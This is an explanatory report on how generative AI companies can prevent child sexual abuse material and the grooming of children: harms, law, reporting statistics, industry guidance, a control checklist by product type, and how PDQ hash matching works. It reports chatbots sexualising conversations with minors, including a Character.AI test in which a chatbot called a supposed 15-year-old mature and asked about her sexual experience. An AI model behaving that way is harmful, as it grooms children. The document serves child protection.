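# Child-safety controls for generative AI companies: dataset screening, detection and red-teaming

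## The harms to prevent and the terms used

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request. People who abuse children use them, and so do teenagers who want to humiliate a classmate. A company that releases one therefore needs controls that keep it from producing sexual material about children, helping abusers, or behaving sexually towards the children who use it. Social networks and file hosts have for years checked uploads against lists of confirmed abuse images, while other controls, such as screening the data that a model learns from, came with generative AI.

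Much of the evidence comes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and works to remove it from the internet. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which has taken reports of suspected child exploitation from the public and from companies since 1998. Its staff sort and label the reports and make them available to police in the US and abroad. IWF analysts may lawfully view and keep CSAM, and the IWF is one of very few hotlines with authority to search for it instead of waiting for reports. Both organisations supply companies with lists of confirmed files.

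### How generative AI figures in the abuse of children

An image model can produce child sexual abuse images without being trained on any. Thorn, a US non-profit that builds child-protection technology, explains in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) that some models can combine concepts they learned separately, such as adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. Thorn calls this compositional generalisation. A model can also learn to produce abuse images from those hidden in its training data.

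IWF, in *Harm without limits* (2026), rejects the argument that AI-generated CSAM harms nobody if the child shown does not exist, or even gives offenders a safe substitute. It cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. These answers count against the idea of a harmless outlet, but they are self-reported and concern abuse material in general, so they cannot show how much offending AI images cause.

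Much of the material involves real children. "Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude one, and the person using the app is often a schoolmate. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had helped make or circulate the pictures. One girl, who was 14 when a classmate did this to her, said the image carried "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo". A study of 11 countries by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL found that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, they reported images they believed to be fake 420 times, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes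 were made with ordinary image editing.

Offenders also use AI to make new images of people whose abuse was photographed years ago. IWF's analysts know one such victim as Olivia. Her abuser assaulted her between the ages of three and eight, and the pictures spread widely. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have used AI to produce more images of her. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of the survivors who answered said they lived in constant fear that someone who had seen their images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey took place before survivors also had to contend with AI-generated images of abuse that never happened.

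Grooming means building a trusting relationship with a child to prepare them for abuse and make them less likely to seek help. Sextortion means threatening to spread a person's private sexual material unless they meet a demand, which may be for more images, sexual acts or money. AI helps offenders with both. They use it to build fake accounts, and they no longer depend on the child for sexual images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender generated one to use as blackmail. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts financial sextortion at 137 reports a day, with or without AI, and NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the US who took their own lives after being targeted. Boys made up 95% of the cases in IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, which covers reports to Report Remove in 2026.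 In 2025, however, girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images for which IWF recorded the child's sex.

Some users upload existing abuse material to a product to alter it or make something new from it. The company then has CSAM on its servers, often depicting a real victim.

Chatbots can cause harm through text alone. A text model can advise an abuser, for instance on keeping a victim silent. Companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, tend to flatter the user, and some steer the conversation towards sex when the user has not asked for it. IWF likens this pattern to grooming when the user is a child. It cites a test on the companion service Character.AI in which a chatbot told a tester posing as a 15-year-old girl that she was mature for her age and asked about her sexual experience. One test cannot show how often this happens to real children. IWF has also found chatbots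 that play child characters for users who want to act out abuse.

Every kind of image adds to the work of police, who must first identify the child so that somebody can find and protect them. When a photorealistic picture shows a child who does not exist, investigators spend time trying to identify that child while real children in danger wait for help. IWF's analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. Defendants may also exploit this confusion by claiming that a real photograph was generated by a model, although IWF says such arguments are still limited.

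### What the terms cover, and where the law differs

Thorn defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. This includes lewd pictures and pictures that focus on the child's genitals, even if they show no sexual act. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that a generative model created entirely or by adding elements to an existing picture. Child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is a broader category that includes CSAM; other images, video and audio that sexualise children; grooming and sextortion text; requests for or advertising of CSAM; and text that promotes sexual interest in children. A text-only chatbot can therefore produce CSEM but not CSAM.

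The legal definition of a minor depends on the jurisdiction; in the UK it is anyone under 18. UK law covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children, and since 2009 it has also covered possession of prohibited non-photographic images, including cartoons and animations. The law applies even when the child depicted is fictional.

US federal law depends largely on whether the child is real. Prosecutors can use the CSAM statutes if the material depicts a real child. If the child is wholly generated, they have to rely on obscenity law, and a district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of such material. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal researcher, writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some but not all AI-generated CSAM, and that it does not protect faked pornography of teenage girls. Pfefferkorn expected platforms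 to report all of it anyway and overload the reporting system. Forty-five states have passed their own statutes against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM. The EU had no uniform ban as of March 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the directive then under negotiation to exempt personal use.

The most important legal fact for a company is that making, possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime in the UK, however the image was produced. The same is true in the US for material that shows a real child. In most safety work, an engineer collects thousands of examples of the content to prevent, trains a detector on them, and then tries to make the model produce more. With CSAM, each of these steps could be a crime, even if the engineer means well.

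Companies therefore depend on the few bodies that are legally allowed to hold the material. OpenAI built the abuse-image detector it released in November 2026 with NCMEC's help, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software and connected the detector to its own review tool. Even IWF's legal permission is limited. In 2025 it acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM on a single chatbot website, but it was not permitted to test whether the chatbots had generated the images. The UK government has since moved to let designated bodies test models. It has also made it a crime to adapt a model to produce CSAM or to distribute such a model, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

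### Five places for a control

Controls can apply to the training data, the model, the input, the output or the account. Before release, a company can screen the data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. After release, the company can check the input (the user's text and any uploaded files) before the model acts on it, and the output before the user sees it. It can also review an account's behaviour over time, restrict what a child's account can do, and suspend or report a user.

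Checking one of these places does not replace checking the others. When a user uploads an abuse file, the company holds a copy even if the model refuses the request. If a child asks about homework and the chatbot's reply turns sexual, the input contains no sign of the harm. Grooming may look harmless in each message and become visible only across weeks of one account's history.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lose most of these safeguards. The developer's checks on input, output and accounts run on its own servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. Only the measures it applied to the training data and the model itself remain, and users can alter the model afterwards. IWF calls open-source systems the tool of choice for offenders who generate CSAM, and its analysts have seen warnings on dark-web forums that people who use hosted services could be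 traced. That suggests account-level monitoring deters some people, but it does not deter everyone, since many of the AI-linked reports that reach NCMEC concern users of companies' own AI tools.

### Precision, recall and prevalence

A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a harmful class. Recall is the share of abusive items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive. Prevalence is the share of all examined items that are abusive. It is a property of the traffic, not the classifier, but it strongly affects precision.

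A hypothetical service has 100,000 uploaded images, of which 10 are abusive, a prevalence of 0.01%. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand. It finds 9 of the 10 abusive images but also flags about 100 innocent ones, so its precision is 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%. On a test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 innocent images, the same classifier would flag 900 abusive images and 1 innocent one, so its precision would be 99.9%.

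In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and a false-positive rate *f* (the share of innocent items wrongly flagged):

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, unless *f* is even smaller. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence in the test set. ROOST notes that OpenAI makes the same point about real-world traffic in the documentation for its new detector, and readers should expect any supplier to do the same.

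### How much is reported

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC has given two totals for 2025. Its *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, gave more than 1.5 million. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and contained nothing that police could act on; most of the Amazon reports concerned possible CSAM in training data. NCMEC's later figure, "more than 400,000", excludes the Amazon reports. It is the better number to use, and it breaks down as follows.

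| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users putting a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ |
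| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 200,000+ |

About half of these reports lack information on how AI was involved. NCMEC also says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. That figure matches the sum of the two upload rows and the 7,000, so four fifths of the 182,000 reports concern files that users uploaded to a tool without a prompt. Such a report is evidence that an abuse file was on a company's service, but not necessarily that the tool generated a new image.

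IWF counts material that its own analysts have assessed. In 2025 they confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The most severe category in UK law covered 65% of these videos, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Pandey reported that IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 in all of 2025.

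AI-generated material is still a small share of IWF's work, appearing in about one in 640 reports in 2025. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* gives 491 reports containing such material that year, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds.

ROOST points out that these figures count what somebody detected and reported, rather than how much abuse there is. Better detection can raise them even if the amount of abuse stays the same. IWF records an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows it, so it probably counts the most convincing fakes as photographs. It also cannot see material that people make and keep on their own computers. Companies leave many AI-generated files unlabelled. Between 2023 and 2025, they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated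 in their reports to NCMEC, whose own staff identified more than 158,000. Just over 300 companies filed any report in 2025, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total.

Changes in reporting rules can affect the number of reports more than changes in offending do. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to a 2024 law that made such reports mandatory.

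## Which controls make up the minimum, and who requires them

The 2024 paper *Safety by Design for Generative AI* is the closest thing to an agreed list of child-safety controls for generative AI, which no law or technical standard provides. Thorn wrote it with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, and seven companies, including Amazon's AI division, Stability AI and the model-hosting sites Civitai and Hugging Face. Most later guidance restates or extends it. Five of its measures are essential: clean data for companies that train models, tests before release, checks on model inputs and outputs, a way for users to report problems, and a way to act on what the company finds.

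### The measures in the 2024 paper

The paper lists seven measures for developing a model, seven for deploying it, and nine for maintaining it once people use it. It rates each measure's impact as "significant" or "incremental" and its scope as narrow, medium or wide. Scope is narrow if one organisation can act alone, and medium or wide if it may need others to cooperate. The paper also notes whether a measure suits closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, or open ones.

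| Stage | Measure | Impact | Scope | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Avoid data sources known to contain abuse material | Significant | Narrow | Both |
| Develop | Find, remove and report abuse material in training data | Significant | Narrow to medium | Both |
| Develop | Keep children out of datasets with adult sexual content | Significant | Medium | Open |
| Develop | Red-team the model (try to make it fail, in order to fix it) | Significant | Medium | Both |
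| Develop | Mark output as AI-generated | Significant | Wide | Both |
| Develop | Write rules for training data and model development | Incremental | Narrow | Both |
| Develop | Forbid customers to use the model to harm children | Incremental | Narrow | Both |
| Deploy | Check inputs and outputs for abusive content | Significant | Narrow | Closed |
| Deploy | Let users report problems | Significant | Narrow | Both |
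| Deploy | Enforce the rules | Significant | Narrow | Closed |
| Deploy | Assess a model before giving people access | Significant | Wide | Both |
| Deploy | Show a warning to people who ask for CSAM | Incremental | Narrow | Closed |
| Deploy | Release in phases, to small groups first | Incremental | Narrow | Both |
| Deploy | Add a child-safety section to the model's documentation | Incremental | Narrow | Both |

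The ratings are estimates, and the paper reports no measurements to support them. Some of the companies that helped write it would have to carry out the measures, and Thorn sells detection software that appears in the paper's list of tools. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what to do first, but they are not evidence of how much abuse a measure prevents.

Enforcement usually means warning or banning a user. The paper extends the idea to the model, so that if a prompt has produced abuse material, the company adds a filter rule that blocks the prompt and its variants.

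For the assessment before access, the paper sorts image and video models by what they can produce. A category 1 model cannot generate CSAM. A category 2a model can do so when a user explicitly asks, and a category 2b model may do so without being asked. Category 2c covers models optimised to generate it, which no company should host. A company with a 2a or 2b model should hold it back until it has added safeguards. A company that cannot retrain or edit the model should offer it only through its own servers, where the company can filter prompts and nobody can download the parameters. This may be the paper's most consequential advice for a small developer that has planned an open release.

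Some of the nine maintenance measures, such as removing "nudify" services from search results, are for search engines and social networks. Others apply to all developers, who should reassess any models they released without a child-safety assessment. When developers report AI-generated files to NCMEC, they should label them as AI-generated, which companies often fail to do. They should also check that their controls still work whenever they release a new model, because a filter that suited the old model may miss what the new one can produce.

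The paper also says a company should not offer its product in a language in which it cannot protect users. If the product works in Spanish, for example, the company needs to detect grooming in Spanish.

### Who signed the principles

Ten companies committed to the principles in April 2024, according to Thorn (2024): Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. Teleperformance, which moderates content for other companies, promised to help its clients meet the principles. Hugging Face and Inflection helped write the paper but are not listed as signatories. Runway, a video-generation company, is not listed either, but McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that Runway's approach closely follows the principles.

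The companies signed nine principles, three for each stage, such as sourcing training data responsibly and hosting models responsibly. These are shorter and looser than the list of measures, which are ways a company "may" put the principles into practice. Some principles also contain their own limits, such as that a company should consider watermarks "as technically feasible". A signatory could therefore leave out a particular measure and still say it had kept its commitment. The companies agreed to publish their progress, but Thorn does not independently verify what they tell it.

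### The guidance that followed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a safety protocol with Thorn on 17 December 2025. Thorn (2025) describes it as an expansion of the 2024 principles with some new practices. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* presents it as a baseline for developers and for platforms that host or distribute models. For hosts, the protocol suggests monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model output. AISI adds that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

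The protocol is voluntary. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government would make it mandatory for all AI developers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited criminal law and the Online Safety Act and said further action was under way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A formal technical standard is taking longer. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the body behind the Wi-Fi standards, authorised project P3462 in March 2024. Its scope, which IEEE describes in nearly the same terms as the 2024 paper, is safeguards against child sexual abuse in developing, deploying and maintaining generative models, whether open or closed. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that the working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. The draft is not among the new standards that IEEE (2025) approved that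 December, or in the 2026 lists, the latest of which covers approvals up to 17 September (IEEE, 2026). A supplier that claims to comply with "IEEE 3462" is therefore probably referring to a draft. Even after approval, it will be a "recommended practice", which is IEEE's term for advice rather than mandatory requirements.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers similar ground in a report on synthetic content, NIST AI 100-4. DataGuidance, a legal-information service, says the report was published on 20 November 2024 and describes its approaches as voluntary. Its chapter on sexual material discusses six techniques: filtering training data, filtering inputs, filtering image outputs, hashing confirmed material (storing a short fingerprint of each file so that copies can be recognised), tracking where content came from, and red-teaming. The list is useful for an image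 generator but much less so for a companion app, because none of the six techniques deals with grooming or account behaviour over time.

The EU finalized its code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task) on 10 July 2025. Thorn, which contributed to the code, says it requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's chapter on systemic risk applies only to developers of the most capable models, so a small company that builds on another company's model will mostly encounter the code through its supplier's documentation.

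OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint, published in April 2026, is largely a proposal for US policy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) lists its three priorities as updating the law on AI-generated and altered CSAM, improving companies' reports and their coordination with investigators, and building safeguards into AI systems. The foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), by two co-chairs of an AI task force of state attorneys general, supports combining detection, refusals and human oversight, because no single technical control is enough. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group, called the plan "half-measures" and said it neglects a whole range of harms. A company could follow good advice on CSAM and still have a chatbot that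 harms children in other ways.

These six documents agree closely, but they are not independent of one another. Thorn co-wrote the 2024 paper and the AISI protocol, advised NIST, contributed to the EU code and gave OpenAI feedback on its blueprint. Michael Simpson, who chairs the IEEE working group, is one of the 2024 paper's Thorn authors. The agreement shows that governments and large developers accept Thorn's list, but it is not independent evidence that the controls work.

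### What the law requires

Most binding laws require companies to respond to abuse material, but fewer require them to look for it or test models beforehand.

Australia has some of the most direct rules for generative AI. An industry standard under its Online Safety Act, in force since December 2024, covers services that carry a real risk of generating the worst classes of material, including child sexual exploitation material. These services must assess the risk, test their models and add safeguards. The standard also covers platforms that distribute models. The regulator, eSafety, can seek civil penalties. Further codes, in force since March 2026, require services including companion chatbots to keep sexual content away from children.

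The UK's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to find and remove CSAM proactively. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends hash matching in its codes of practice for higher-risk services such as file-sharing sites. The Act was designed around search engines, pornography sites and services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom has said that a chatbot may fall outside the Act if it only talks to its own user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Ministers said in early 2026 that they would close this gap. Developers should check whether the Act now covers them, but the criminal law on CSAM applies to them either way.

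EU law does not impose a general duty to search for CSAM. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to act on notices of illegal content, but it bars governments from requiring general monitoring. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document those models.

Scanning private messages raises a separate problem in the EU, where privacy rules protect the confidentiality of communications. From 2021, a temporary exemption let messaging and webmail providers scan for CSAM voluntarily, but it expired on 3 April 2026, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating a permanent law. The lapse affects services that carry messages between people, including AI products that let users message one another. Owners of such products need current legal advice before scanning messages in the EU. The lapse probably does not affect ordinary chatbots, where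 the user writes to a machine, or the files that a company screens before training.

US federal law requires certain online providers to report CSAM when they become aware of it, but it does not require them to search for it. Whether an AI developer is such a provider depends on what its service does, and Thorn advises companies to consult a lawyer about this. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that host user content to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. In California, operators of companion chatbots have had to take reasonable measures since January 2026 to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a user they know to be a minor, or from telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

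A company could therefore meet the requirements of US federal law while releasing an image generator with no filter and acting only after it receives complaints. The reasons to build most of the controls in the 2024 paper are to prevent harm and to avoid the criminal liability that comes with having child sexual abuse material on a server.

### Which product needs which control

The relevance ratings in the 2024 paper are set by type of organisation, such as a developer or a search engine. A company also needs to know what its product requires, so the allocation below is by type of product. It is a judgement based on how each type can cause harm. "If it trains" includes fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data).

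| Control | Text-only chatbot | Image or video generator | Product with uploads | Companion app | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written ban and a procedure for finds | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Matching files against known material | No files to match | If users can upload | Essential | If users can upload | Training data only |
| Image classifier | Not needed | Essential on outputs | Essential on uploads | If it handles images | Training data only |
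| Text checks | Essential on prompts and replies | Essential on prompts | If it accepts prompts | Essential over whole conversations | Impossible after download |
| Training the model to refuse | Essential | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Essential, but users can alter the model |
| Screening training data | If it trains | If it trains | If it trains | If it trains | Essential |
| Keeping children apart from adult sexual content in the data | Not applicable | If it trains | If it trains an image model | If it trains an image model | Essential for image, video and audio models |
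| Testing before release | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| User reports and account bans | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Reports only |
| Limits on children's accounts | If children may use it | If children may use it | If children may use it | Essential | Impossible after download |

An image generator needs checks on both the prompt and the picture. A harmless prompt can still produce a harmful picture, which is why the paper has a separate category for models that generate CSAM when the user hasn't asked for it. Checking only the picture would miss users who repeatedly try and fail to generate abuse material.

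Any product that accepts uploads needs file matching. Even a photo editor with no text box can receive abuse files, and such uploads make up a large part of the AI-linked reports to NCMEC.

Companies that run companion apps have to check the chatbot's messages as carefully as the user's. They also need some way of knowing which users are children, so that they can apply stricter limits to them and recognise when a chatbot exchange they would permit for an adult involves a 13-year-old.

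A developer releasing an open-weight model has to do nearly all the child-safety work before publication, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. Thorn's 2025 review argues that developers should give open models the same data cleaning, documented misuse tests and user reporting as closed ones, and invest in research on safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model.

Coding tools and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, do not fit neatly into these columns. Someone could use one to build a "nudify" app or to automate sextortion. Thorn wrote in October 2025 that it was not yet seeing meaningful measures against this. Agents have since become far more capable and common, so a company that offers one should treat requests for either as abuse in their own right. An image classifier would not catch this misuse, because the agent's output is code.

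### What a ten-person company should build first

A company this small will probably build on another company's model and buy its detection tools. The cheapest protection is to leave out features it cannot protect. If the product does not need uploads, sexual content or a tenth language, removing them also removes the controls they would require. The remaining work is best done in roughly this order:

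1. Write the ban, make one person responsible, and agree with a lawyer what happens when somebody finds CSAM. This has to come before any detector. Otherwise an engineer may respond to the first alert by posting the file in a work chat.
2. Require an account for generating images or uploading files. The 2024 paper treats both as high-risk uses and suggests several levels of identification, from a verified email address to an identity document. A company cannot ban an anonymous user effectively, and it can tell the police little about one.
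3. If users can upload files, match every file against lists of known material before the model processes it. The paper lists existing tools from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Thorn, so there is no reason for a small team to write its own.
4. Add checks on prompts and outputs, with a classifier for new images if the product handles them. For a companion app, add the limits for children at this point too.
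5. Add a report button inside the product and a way to suspend accounts, and make sure that somebody reads the reports.
6. Test the whole product within the law, then release it to a small group and watch for abuse before opening it to everyone. The paper rates phased release as only incremental, but it costs a small company little and limits the damage if an earlier step has failed.

All six steps come before the general launch. If the company trains or fine-tunes a model, data screening comes right after the first step, because a filter added later does not remove what the model has learned. The model supplier's safeguards can reduce the work, but the company should ask the supplier what they cover, including whether they check more than single prompts, and test them in its own product.

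The paper rates a written ban as incremental, and a ban alone stops hardly anybody. It still comes first here because the company needs it to justify suspending an account.

Thorn warns that reviewing this material can cause lasting trauma, and a team of ten cannot easily rotate the work or support a colleague who has to do it. An outside moderation service may be a better choice for a small company, provided the company checks how the service looks after its own staff.

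### Marking content as AI-generated

Provenance marking records where a picture or video came from. One method attaches a signed record to the file. The record can include the prompt and any source images. Another method hides a signal, called a watermark, in the picture itself, but this usually shows only whether a particular tool made the picture. Thorn recommends using both methods because people can strip out either one. It also recommends giving hotlines and police access to any tool they need to read the marks.

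Thorn rates marking as significant because it can help investigators tell quickly whether they may be looking for a real child. But marking does not stop a model from producing the image, and an unmarked image may still be AI-generated. Thorn found in 2025 that almost no releases of open-source models, which offenders favour, used provenance measures. A company that generates images should add marking once its checks on inputs, outputs and accounts are working.

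## Matching files against known abuse material

Hash matching computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file a company handles and compares it with a list of hashes from confirmed CSAM. The company can hold this list without holding any of the images. A generative AI company can run the check on its training data, user uploads and the pictures its model produces. The check finds only known material, so the company needs a classifier to detect new images.

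Matching files against known abuse material is among the more trusted tools in this field. When Ofcom finalised new rules in November 2026, it expressed strong confidence in tools that find CSAM images but not in automatic detection of other harms (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is the same for identical files but changes completely if even one bit differs. Two different files almost never share a hash by accident, and lookups are fast because software only has to search a list of known hashes for an identical entry. But saving a photograph in another format, or sending it through an app that compresses it, produces a file with a new hash that no longer matches.

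Software computes a perceptual hash from how a picture looks, so a slightly changed picture gets a slightly changed hash. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), by researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, explains why police need such hashes. Files change slightly as people and services share them, and an investigator has to look again at every copy that software fails to recognise. The paper puts these repeat viewings at hundreds of thousands a year in Australian law enforcement alone, which it calls a conservative estimate.

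Perceptual hashes take longer to compute and compare, and they can match pictures that merely look alike. On a laptop, the Australian team computed 90% of MD5 hashes within 0.02 seconds each, while most perceptual hashes took up to about 0.08 seconds, which is quick enough for uploads. For a training set of billions of images, it makes sense to remove exact copies first and run the perceptual check on the rest.

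### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is a perceptual hash for still images. Facebook, now Meta, released it as open-source code in August 2019 together with a video algorithm. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), both grew out of detecting abuse across billions of posts. The steps below follow a version of PDQ written in the Go programming language and listed on pkg.go.dev.

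1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Turn it grey. Each pixel's brightness is a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values, with green counting most because the eye is most sensitive to it.
3. Blur the grey picture and shrink it to 64 × 64 pixels. Each remaining pixel is an average over its neighbourhood, so a small shift in the picture changes it little.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves capture broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves capture fine detail. Keep a 16 × 16 block of low-frequency values and discard the others.
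5. Find the median of those 256 values. Write 1 for each value above the median and 0 for each of the others.

The result is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Compression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, which step 4 discards, so the bits tend not to change under either. Two and a half million such hashes would fit in 80 megabytes.

PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which is low when the picture has few features. The hash of a plain wall or a black frame contains little information about the picture, so a company should leave such hashes out of perceptual matching.

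### Hamming distance and the match threshold

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which their bits differ. For example, the short hashes 10110100 and 10011100 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2.

PDQ distances run from 0 to 256. Under Meta's instructions, which the Go version quotes, two pictures match at a distance of 31 or less. An uploaded picture whose hash differs from a listed one in 20 of 256 bits therefore counts as a match. The hashes of unrelated pictures agree on each bit about half the time, so they differ in about 128 bits on average. Facebook's design document for PDQ, excerpted in CSDN's *Facebook的PDQ与TMK+PDQF*, gives the same average and a range of about 90 to 160 for most random pairs.

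That document recommends a threshold of 30, and 20 or less for a confident match. Thresholds of 30 and 31 accept almost exactly the same pairs, because the distance between two PDQ hashes is almost always even. The median in step 5 gives nearly every hash exactly 128 ones. If the first hash has a 1 at *k* positions where the second has a 0, the second must therefore have a 1 at *k* positions where the first has a 0, which makes the distance 2*k*.

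### PhotoDNA and video hashes

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the standard tool for detecting CSAM, is older and more widely used than PDQ. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), it converts a picture to greyscale, reduces it to 400 × 400 pixels, applies a filter and divides the result into parts. It then compares measurements from these parts with those of pictures on a list of known abuse material. Microsoft charges nothing for PhotoDNA but requires a licence agreement, and outside researchers cannot easily obtain it. For that reason, McKeown and Buchanan left it out of the large comparison in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022). It therefore has far less public evidence behind it than PDQ, and a company that relies on PhotoDNA should ask for test results.

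Video needs its own methods, because a clip can change in length and frame rate as well as in appearance. Facebook's TMK+PDQF samples a video at 15 frames a second, computes a version of PDQ for each frame and combines the results into averages over time. The full hash is 258 kilobytes. Software first compares a one-kilobyte summary of each video, and compares the rest of the hashes only if the summaries are similar enough. vPDQ, a simpler method in Meta's code collection, counts how many similar frames two videos share. Google offers YouTube's proprietary CSAI Match to certain partners.

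Software cannot compare hashes made by different algorithms. A company that uses TMK+PDQF cannot match videos against a list of CSAI Match hashes, so somebody with lawful access to the original videos has to compute TMK+PDQF hashes for them. The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, began a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google in 2022 to fill such gaps. Its *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* says the project has helped to hash and detect more than 750,000 videos. Before choosing an algorithm, a company should check which hash formats its list comes in.

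### How PDQ copes with ordinary edits

Dalins and colleagues used a test set of real abuse material, which most researchers cannot lawfully possess. It contained 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from ten Australian investigations. They made altered copies and measured how far each copy's hash was from the original's. McKeown and Buchanan did the same with 250,000 ordinary photographs from Flickr. The table shows their distances converted from fractions to bits.

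| Change to the picture | Result for PDQ | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in another format | 99.96% of copies within 30 bits, about 95% unchanged | Dalins and colleagues |
| Text added | Most copies within 10 bits, the vast majority within 20 | Dalins and colleagues |
| Heavily compressed | 2 bits on average | McKeown and Buchanan |
| Enlarged by half | 6 bits on average | McKeown and Buchanan |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 bits on average | McKeown and Buchanan |

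Files undergo these changes in normal use, and PDQ handles them well on average, but it sometimes fails. Under each of the last three changes, at least one photograph's hash changed by more than 110 bits. Very small pictures are also harder to match, which matters because training sets often include thumbnails. In the Australian test, PDQ with a threshold of 30 matched almost every copy reduced to 256 pixels on its longer side but missed many at 64 pixels.

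Perceptual hashes need a matching threshold because compressing a photograph can change its hash. Only 23% of the compressed photographs kept the same PDQ hash, so a company that accepted only identical hashes would miss the other 77%.

Video results were similar. TMK+PDQF recognised every video after its format was changed, its bitrate lowered or its picture size halved, and most videos with text scrolling across them. Computing the hash took about 90 seconds per hour of footage.

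PDQ's designers built it for changes that nobody makes in order to escape detection, and deliberate alteration can defeat matching.

### How often unrelated pictures match

McKeown and Buchanan also compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The average PDQ distance was 128 bits, matching the prediction in the design document, with a standard deviation of about 8. A threshold of 31 is nearly twelve standard deviations below that average, so photographs should almost never match by chance.

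Even so, the closest pair in the test was only 10 bits apart. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so the most likely explanation is that the two photographs were similar, for instance two shots taken a second apart.

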